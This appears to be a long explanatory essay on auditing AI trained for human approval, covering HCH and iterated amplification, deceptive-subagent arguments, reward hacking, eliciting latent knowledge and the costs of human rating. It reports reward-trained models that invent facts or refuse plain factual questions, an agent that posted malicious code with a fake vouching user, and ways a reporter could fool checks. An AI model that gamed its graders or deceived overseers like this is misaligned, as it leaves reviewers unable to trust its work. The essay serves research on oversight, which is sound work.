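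Suppose a city asks Hugh whether to build a tram line and gives him 15 minutes to answer. He can't research the whole question in that time, so he asks the machine how many people would ride the tram, what it would cost, which shops would lose trade during construction, what else the money could buy, and how similar lines have done elsewhere. Each question goes to a copy of Hugh who has 15 minutes and a machine of his own. The copy asked about passengers may ask his machine how many people live near the planned stops. When the answers come back, Hugh combines them into a recommendation.

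The ideal version has no bottom level. A real one must stop somewhere, and the cost depends mostly on where. With five sub-questions per person and six levels below the top, the number of people is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

At 15 minutes per person, that comes to about 4,900 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work on one question. A seventh level would raise the number of people to 97,656.

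The city can get its answer in much less time than the total hours worked. If everyone sends out all five questions at once, the longest chain contains seven people, and the answer arrives after an hour and three quarters. If each question depends on the previous answer, nobody can work in parallel and the city waits the full 4,900 hours.

Errors also add up. Suppose the final answer is right only if all 19,531 pieces are right, and mistakes are independent. Each person could then err at most about once in 28,000 tries for the final answer to have an even chance of being right. No one is that reliable, so Hugh would have to use some of his questions to check the answers to others.

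### Replacing the tree with a trained imitator

Nobody can run HCH exactly, because nobody can copy Hugh. *Humans consulting HCH* defines versions that a machine learning team could build. In one of them, a prediction algorithm P answers each question by predicting what Hugh would say if he could consult P's predictions. Engineers can train P on Hugh's recorded answers, because Hugh with access to P is an ordinary person using a computer program. They could not train P to predict the ideal HCH directly, because nobody knows what the ideal HCH would answer.

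Iterated amplification turns this into a training procedure:

1. Hugh answers questions alone, 15 minutes each, and engineers train a model, M0, to imitate him.
2. Hugh answers harder questions and may put five sub-questions to M0. Engineers train a new model, M1, to imitate the answers that Hugh gives with this help.
3. Hugh repeats the exercise with M1 as his assistant, which yields M2, and so on.

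M1 stands in for Hugh and five copies, M2 for 31 people, and M6 for the whole tree of 19,531. If each of the seven models needs 1,000 recorded answers, Hugh works for 1,750 hours, about a third of the labour in a single tree. After that, each new question needs only computation. The labour saved grows with every round. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, points out that a hundred rounds with two sub-questions each would give an approximation, though probably a rather bad one, of an organisation of 2^100 people.

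The drawback of using M6 is that nobody can see how it reaches its answer. Hugh's own thinking is a black box in both schemes, but the tree keeps a record of what each copy of him was asked and what he answered. If the city's recommendation rests on a silly passenger forecast, an auditor can find the copy who made it and see what he was told. M6 produces the recommendation in one step, with no such record. The auditor can have Hugh put his five sub-questions to M5 and compare the results, but M5's answers have no record behind them either, and tracing them all the way down would mean running the whole tree. Mistakes also pass from one model to the next. If M0 is wrong about construction costs and Hugh doesn't notice, M1 learns the mistake as part of how Hugh answers.

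Another version in *Humans consulting HCH* replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The algorithm searches for the answer that Hugh would score highest, and Hugh may consult the same algorithm before he scores it. Christiano guessed that this version could probably use the full ability of the underlying algorithm, and was less hopeful about the predictive version. But training a system to win Hugh's approval reintroduces the gap between what people approve of and what they want. Christiano describes a similar tension in how cautious Hugh should be, since rejecting whatever he can't follow makes the system safer but less capable.

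### Whether small pieces of work add up

All of this assumes that people can break hard problems into pieces that someone can finish in minutes without understanding the whole. Researchers call this factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, lists several tools that Ought built to study it, including a web app for splitting questions into sub-questions. Another project was a game called relay programming.

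In the relay, each player had about ten minutes to work on a programming puzzle before passing written notes to the next player. The game's inventor suggested a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form five cubes, including itself. The inventor was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a relay would take at least 50 times as long, which comes to 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. On easier puzzles, he thought it plausible that a later player would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle.

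A participant told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that players generally spent most of their turns catching up, repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalls one of the exceptions, a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. One player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

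The difference between the two puzzles probably matters more than the overall score. A test for primes has a clear specification, so someone can write one without knowing what it is for. The cube puzzle becomes easy once a player thinks of sorting each cube's digits and looking for five that match, but there is no obvious way to split that idea into parts that can be delegated.

Wentworth thinks the relay confirms what anyone who has worked in a company already knows. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and argues that real bureaucracies fail even though most people in them are honestly trying to help. For example, a business owner who knows the business and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as production-line work. But a scheme that relies on dividing problems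 has to divide all of them, and a single problem that doesn't divide well can spoil the result.

He also expects large trees to spread bad ideas. For example, a copy of Hugh near the bottom might ignore his question about bus routes and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each level passes it up, whether or not it is true. If one answer in a thousand contained such a message, a tree of 19,531 people would produce about 20 of them, and the most gripping would have the best chance of reaching the top.

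Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, doubts that evidence from companies applies to it. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things, whereas copies of Hugh all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Another participant described a house share early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. The negotiations ended when they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The housemates had lacked information about how much each risk mattered to the others, and copies of Hugh working on different questions would lack information too.

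Shah's reply is stronger. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, while a scheme that runs one model many times has to work out each procedure only once, so it can use far more elaborate ones. Wentworth accepted this point and added that if the case for HCH depends on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now. Shah's other argument, that an enormous tree would have strategies unavailable to any human organisation, is weaker because real bureaucracies do not seem to improve as they grow.

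The relay is modest evidence either way. Its players worked in a chain and inherited whatever their predecessor left, whereas Hugh chooses his own sub-questions. Ought also tested hard cases on purpose. The main obstacle was reading time, which would matter much less for a model that can read long notes in seconds. Ten minutes was very little even for people, and Shah would have been considerably more optimistic if they had been given 30.

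### Whether an accurate imitator is safe

Iterated amplification also requires harmless imitators. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very good imitator would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it towards good imitation.

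The argument covers one imitator at a time. The historical record is less reassuring about what the whole tree would do, because nobody has ever had 19,530 copies of themselves to consult.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that even a single imitator is dangerous. The most serious is adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A network might develop a subagent, a part that has its own goal and understands it is in training. The subagent would imitate people faithfully so that training does not change it, then pursue its own goal once the network is in use. Until then it would behave exactly as an honest imitator does, so no test on the training data could distinguish the two.

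One of their replies is that the subagent has no reason to hold the necessary beliefs. It exists only because it helps to predict people, which requires knowledge about the world but not the belief that its own choices will have effects after the current prediction is finished. This reply seems less convincing for a language model trained on many descriptions of how engineers train and deploy language models. The model could form such beliefs from those descriptions, even if nothing forces it to apply them to itself.

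Their other reply is better. During training, some other part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and the subagent only approves the result every time. Training adjusts every parameter that could improve the predictions, so it should gradually replace the subagent with a constant "yes" and use the freed parameters to predict better. If the subagent shares its parameters with the part that imitates people, its separate abilities should fade, much as a network trained on both pictures and music would get worse at music after long training on pictures alone. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network.

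In 2016, Christiano made a stranger argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A powerful predictor evaluates many explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings in a simulated universe deliberately broadcast the data, hoping that somebody is using their universe to make predictions. Their broadcast matches human behaviour perfectly for years, then includes one well-timed "mistake" that serves their own ends. Past data can't refute this explanation, because the broadcast matches the truth until the mistake.

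Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation of the predictor's data is available. The beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some range of important and exploitable worlds, but the data could instead be explained as coming directly from that range. If leaving the beings out shortens the explanation by 20 bits, a predictor that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit will favour the shorter one by about a million to one. This reply works only if including the beings makes the explanation longer, and nobody has measured whether it does.

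Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argues that a system able to simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter address the worry that the system would use this ability to seize power. They reply that a planning routine only returns a plan for the problem it receives. If the imitator simulates someone planning to build computers, the routine may list the emails that person would send, but nothing in the imitator sends them. This reply works for a system that only predicts. It is less reassuring once engineers connect the imitator to an email account, although the emails should still resemble the ones a person would write.

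Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term and be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious extinction risk. RLHF takes a model that imitates text and optimises it for reward, so their argument does not cover the resulting chatbot. It would cover M0 if the engineers stopped at imitation. M0 would then be about as capable as Hugh given 15 minutes, and any greater ability would have to come from combining many of its answers.

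## Auditing a system trained on human approval

RLHF trains a chatbot to win predicted human approval, and its developers then test it largely by asking people whether they approve of its answers. Their approval cannot show whether the chatbot is good or has only learned what people like.

### A transit system that looks good

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate this problem in *Thoughts on Human Models* with an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

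Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had no human model. An AI that models only transport could produce a bad design that looks good, but only by accident. An AI that also models what reviewers like can persuade them to accept a bad design, and a convincing design may be easier to find than a good one. The developers want an independent audit, meaning a check whose errors the system does not share. The more information the system has about human judgement, the less independent a human review of it becomes. Kumar and Garrabrant also object to human models for other reasons, such as the damage a bug could do, but this objection applies even to a system without bugs.

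Some invented numbers show how much it can matter. Suppose 10% of designs are good, and reviewers like 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 are good and look good, and 45 are bad but look good, so

P(good | looks good) = 90 / (90 + 45) = 0.67

Now suppose that optimisation for approval raises the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 60%. The 45 becomes 540, and

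P(good | looks good) = 90 / (90 + 540) = 0.14

The reviewers are exactly as careful as before but now pass 63% of designs instead of 13.5%, an increase the developers could easily mistake for progress.

Training for approval would probably improve the designs too, since reviewers do prefer good ones. If training made half of all designs good, a design that looked good would be good with probability 0.60, which is much better than 0.14. But the review would add little, raising the probability only from 0.50 to 0.60. With the original numbers, the review raised it from 0.10 to 0.67.

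Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a design, the developers change the system and try again, which also selects for designs that get past the reviewers. With the original numbers, developers end up with a bad design 4.5% of the time if they give up after one rejection, and 33% of the time if they keep trying fresh versions until one passes.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, and they worry about it less than about in-loop optimisation, where training itself rewards approval. A team might debug a system a few dozen times, whereas training adjusts it over and over. Debugging also doesn't change the 5% as long as each version is a fresh attempt, while training for approval raises it. In practice, developers fix whatever the reviewers complained about, so debugging would raise it too, but more slowly.

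Both are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the effect to teaching to the test. A student's mark reflects what they know if they study the material, but if they study only past papers, it reflects how well they take tests, and the higher the mark, the less it reveals about their knowledge.

### How far scores drift from quality

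Researchers can measure Goodhart's law in reward models by optimising against one score and checking the results with another. When Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in 2023, they found reward-model over-optimisation: as they optimised harder, the first score kept rising while the second peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) criticises the experiment, and much later work, for using a second reward model as "ground truth" in place of human labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

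Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rising score is empty. They trained small language models against reward models and used two larger reward models to judge quality, with all scores on a common scale. Their "capture index" is

capture index = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in score)

For example, if the score rises by 2 and quality by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the gain in score is not matched by a gain in quality. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the models. Quality levelled off instead of falling, which the team attributes to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

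What the language models learned depended on which answers the reward model scored highly, and none of the reward models could check facts. One kind gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95% before training. The other kind gave high scores to displays of diligence. Two groups of models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up, which a busy rater might well have found helpful.

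Training the reward models on more comparisons reduced the problem. When the team picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 with 80,000. But those comparisons came from the same larger reward models that judged quality, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes human raters would have made. The reward models were also tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be harder to exploit. The 41–66% range is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap in a commercial chatbot.

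Questions with known answers allow a stricter check. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model as it was trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

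Not every flawed reward model does this kind of harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so picking the top-scoring one does no damage. Errors matter when they favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly finds that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the best answers rather than overall. A reward model could be right about 99 answers in 100 and still be useless if the hundredth is a terrible answer that gets the top score.

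In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His example was an AISI test in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project and invented a user to vouch for it, to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

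That incident is alarming because the maintainer's review was the audit, and the agent tried to sway the maintainer instead of improving the code. Still, one test and small models that refuse to answer factual questions are both a long way from a takeover. Christiano's forecast also depends on how fast he expects AI to improve, which experiments on reward models cannot settle. In *Paul Christiano*, a summary of a later interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

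### Asking the system what it knows

If the transit AI knows that its design will flood in heavy rain, the simplest audit would be to ask it. Getting a system to honestly report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a plan that rates well. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it hangs in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the picture somewhere in its calculations.

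The engineers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in these cases. The direct translator reads what happened from the predictor's internal state and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

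| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where neither reporter makes errors. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which one training would produce. But if misleading footage causes a person to mislabel even one training case, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

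The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the diamond story, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family tries to detect a human simulator by the model of human beliefs it has to contain. Engineers could check whether a second AI can predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activations, and penalise the reporter if the second AI succeeds.

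The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which is the same reporter with its workings scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can reuse any part of it. It still answers engineers' questions, but the second AI learns nothing from its activations, so it passes the check. Scrambling makes the reporter more complicated, but if predicting people is much easier than translating the predictor's concepts into human ones, the scrambled simulator may still be simpler and faster than the honest reporter. In that case, training that favours simple, fast reporters would favour the simulator.

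This shows only that the check can fail. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it can describe one plausible case in which the method fails, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces scrambled simulators. Still, an auditor couldn't tell from a clean result whether the reporter is honest or its model of people is well hidden.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of the argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature but have no record of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on whether the sun shone. The theorem states that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may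 instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluation would mark as true. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals, even perfect data fit two explanations. The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the system.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to overcome the limits of evaluators. They label each training example with the quality of its evaluator, then ask the trained model to answer for a better evaluator than any in its training. In one experiment, the model checked simple sums and earned rewards for agreeing with wrong answers, with larger rewards when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. When the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without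 labels. Three of the nine training runs showed no benefit.

The Alignment Research Center had already considered labelled evaluators and found a problem. The easiest way for a model to fit such data is to learn how the real evaluators behaved at each label, which gives it no guidance for a label that no real evaluator could have earned. The model already knows enough arithmetic to imitate an evaluator who never accepts that 3 + 4 = 8, but it has no example to follow for an evaluator whom no camera trick could fool.

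### Evidence that fails together

Auditors rarely rely on one check, and several imperfect checks can be reliable together. In the original transit example, a design that looks good is actually good with probability 0.67. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, a design that passes both reviews is good with probability 0.97. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 0.67.

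*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies this point to a popular plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI agents research whether the next generation is safe to use. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Suppose they write ten papers, each finding evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, they could all be wrong.

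A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Start with an even chance that the new model is scheming, and suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and leave about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose that, after reading the papers, the reviewers still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

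0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

This is about fifty times higher, although nobody has found a mistake in any of the papers.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect worse from AI. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Training on human feedback also removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may make other errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also write so much that reviewers have to hurry.

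If an agent picks out the few most important papers for people to check properly, the reviewers have to trust its choice. They also cannot wait for the errors to surface. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments corrected them, but the corresponding experiment in alignment is to release the new model and see whether it acts against its developers.

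So far this is only an argument, and the size of the problem is unknown. Wang and colleagues offer a little reassurance about one source of correlation. They found that reward models scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but language models gained no advantage from training against a reward model of the same family. They also tried giving each answer the lower of the scores from two reward models of different families. This did worse than using one reward model alone, probably because neither could check facts, so their agreement was no evidence of truth.

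### Making an audit more independent

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a finished system on human judgements not used in its training. Fresh raters help because the system has had no chance to adapt to their quirks. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also used fresh judgements during training. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a stronger AI model standing in for the human expert. Training against a weak grader went wrong within a few hundred steps and achieved 8% of the possible improvement in the stories and 39% in the plans. When they regularly retrained the grader on new expert feedback, they achieved about 80% of the possible improvement in the stories, using up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training needed.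 For the plans, they achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer.

The expert's written comments mattered, because graders that learned only from the expert's scores broke down within 200 steps after every update. Fresh feedback corrects a grader that has drifted away from the expert, but it doesn't correct the expert's own mistakes. Bringing in new raters also doesn't remove a bias that all raters share.

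Wang and colleagues added random audits to training, in which they replaced the reward model's score with the quality score for a sample of answers and penalized those the reward model had overrated by too much. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Outside judges preferred the trained model to the original 71.4% of the time when 20% of answers were audited, 67.2% when 2% were audited at ten times the penalty, and 66.6% with no audits. When a fixed rule chose which answers to audit, weak evidence suggested that the model learned to stay just inside the rule. The team needed outside judges because the quality score was no longer a neutral test once it was part of training, and developers who train on the results of an audit likewise need a new audit afterwards.

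Held-out outcomes are a stronger check because they don't depend on anyone's approval. The legal model's reward looked good until someone compared its answers with the correct ones. For research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using finished projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. An agent could continue such a project from the halfway point, and auditors could compare its conclusions with the original researchers' findings. This is probably the best test available, but it only covers questions that someone has already answered. The new city won't have passenger figures until it builds the tram, and nobody can safely collect outcomes on whether a powerful AI will try to take over.

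More time would let reviewers catch more bad designs. In the transit example with approval training, 60% of bad designs look good. If a week of study exposed two-thirds of those and rejected no good ones, a design that survived would be good with probability 0.33 instead of 0.14. Reviewers would have to expose 11 in every 12 to bring that probability back to 0.67. If the developers then trained the AI to pass the week-long review, the share of bad designs that survive would start to rise again. The Alignment Research Center makes the same objection to training reporters on ever more careful judgements. The reporter may learn to predict a judge somewhat more careful than any in the data, and that judge could still miss some kinds of tampering.

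The last reply is to give reviewers an AI critic that points out flaws. Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one, so a critic could expose bad designs that a person would have passed. The critic would be much less useful if it missed the same flaws as its human reviewer, which might happen if it were trained to impress people. Reviewers may also rely on it too much, as Shi and colleagues' raters seemed to do when they had AI help. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* raises a similar concern about ethics committees that use AI to sort research proposals, though it lists debate between AI systems among the remedies.

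Developers can test a critic before they rely on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes that one team have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. The first team knows how many errors it planted, so developers can directly estimate how many the reviewers miss. The estimate will be too optimistic if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which seems likely when the real ones come from a system trained to satisfy the same reviewers.

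## What human judgement costs and what AI raters save

Fresh raters and week-long reviews would make an audit more reliable, but somebody has to pay for them. The cost of a set of human judgements is roughly

cost = items × raters per item × minutes per judgement × wage per minute

Suppose a developer wants ordinary raters to compare 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three raters per pair and two minutes per comparison. That takes 1,000 hours. According to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from a company that recruits people to train AI systems, the average US wage for this work was $31 an hour in early 2026. The comparisons would cost $31,000, or $3.10 per pair.

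Now suppose the developer wants three doctors to check each of 10,000 medical answers, at half an hour per check. That takes 15,000 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor advertises an average rate of $86 an hour for its experts. At that rate, the checks cost $1.29 million, or $129 per answer. Each doctor's judgement costs about 42 times as much as an ordinary rater's, mainly because it takes fifteen times as long, while the hourly rate is less than three times as high.

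Wages are only part of the price. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend, so the developer would pay between $1.8 million and $2.2 million for the doctors. Some specialists are much more expensive, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests. Schemes that simulate long deliberation would be unaffordable at these prices if real people did the work. Even at the ordinary wage, Hugh's tram question, with six levels of copies below him, would cost about $150,000.

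### How many raters an item needs

Developers pay several people to judge the same item because one person's judgement is unreliable. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had two members of their team independently judge 50 pairs of texts for each of two tasks. The two agreed on 80% of pairs when choosing the more helpful chatbot answer, but on only 60% when choosing the better summary, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

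A simple model shows what this does to the bill. Assume that each pair has a right answer, that every rater finds it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 80% on helpfulness implies that a single rater is right about 89% of the time, and agreement of 60% on summaries implies about 72%. A majority of three raters would be right 96% of the time on helpfulness and 81% on summaries. A majority of five would be right 87% of the time on summaries. Going from one rater to five on summaries therefore costs five times as much and removes about half of the errors.

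Real raters do worse than this if they share a bias. They may also disagree because they want different things from a summary, and adding raters then gives a more precise measure of the disagreement without resolving it.

### Human data beside computation

Estimates of how much AI companies spend on human data vary widely, partly because people compare that spending with different things. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies and found that the total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year.

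That ratio overstates the relative cost of human data. The labelling companies' revenue covers everything they sold, while the computing figure leaves out the experiments before a final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, estimated that final runs took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. If other companies had a similar split, human data cost about a third as much as research computation.

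In small projects, people can easily cost more than machines. Zhu and Kang describe SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, which needed $360 of computation and 600 high-quality annotations. They assumed that each annotation cost $100, which is close to the doctors' $129, for a total of $60,000. Even at $10 each, the annotations would have cost about 17 times as much as the computation.

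At the largest companies, computation probably now costs more than human data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter. For human data, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruiter's guide, repeats a figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each major lab, which it credits to TIME by way of micro1, a company that sells such data. This source is weak, and Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies can't confirm the figure because it doesn't list human data separately. If the figure is about right, OpenAI's yearly spending on human data is about 2% of what it has committed to computation for 2026.

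Money is therefore unlikely to be the main limit for a company of that size. The supply of skilled labour is harder to expand. Mercor pays its experts about $2 million a day, which buys about 23,000 hours at $86 an hour. If all of those experts were doctors, and three of them checked each medical answer, they would get through about 15,500 answers a day, which a chatbot running in a data centre can write in minutes.

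### When reviewers run out of time

At software companies, AI already produces work faster than people can check it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

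Output per developer doubled. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Because the volume had tripled, the number with comments still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The lower share doesn't mean that reviewers cared less, since the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The number that the same reviewer approved without comment doubled.

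The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, since more bad code would probably have led developers to undo a larger share of changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or perhaps the missing human comments would not have prevented many reversals.

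Reversals are a rough measure, though. They count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Software also gives unusually clear feedback, because bad code often fails a test or crashes. Mistakes are harder to notice in something like a subtly misleading medical answer.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for who had contributed them. The exception was a group the paper calls "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from an already low 50% or so in early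 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review.

### AI raters on an equal budget

Using a language model as the judge saves human time. An AI rater reads the same items as a human rater, usually with written instructions on what to prefer, and returns a score or a choice. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that each comparison cost $0.06 with an AI rater and $0.67 with a human one.

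The gap has since widened. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, one language model wrote a conversation with two possible answers, and a second voted 32 times on which answer was better, with the order shuffled each time. This cost about one cent per pair for chatbot answers and two cents for summaries. The team estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on the reported labour cost of an older dataset. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons of chatbot answers or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

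The team trained three small language models on each kind of data and compared the results at equal cost. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. With $13,000 of human comparisons of chatbot answers, two of the three models beat the best result from synthetic data. For summaries, human data never caught up. A small amount of human data made one model worse. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples, and 53% after 12,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

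These results strongly favour synthetic data, but an AI judge decided which summaries and answers were better. The judge agreed with the two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That check covered only 50 pairs per task, and it cannot rule out that the judge has some of the same preferences as the AI rater that produced the training data. AI ratings look like a very cheap way to reach a decent standard, but it is doubtful that they can improve models beyond it, because the synthetic data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars, while the human data was still improving the models at $13,000.

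### Biases of AI raters

Researchers noticed early that AI raters respond to things that should not matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the raters it tested favoured whichever answer came first, and that some preferred longer answers even when the extra text was only repetition. The study could not establish whether the raters favoured their own writing, but the reward models that Wang and colleagues tested did so slightly.

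Newer raters are less susceptible to bias but not immune. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested raters for 12 biases, including length, answer order, appeals to authority, and race. The table gives some of the rates as percentages. A higher percentage means the rater was easier to mislead.

| AI rater | Length | Authority | Order | Race | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
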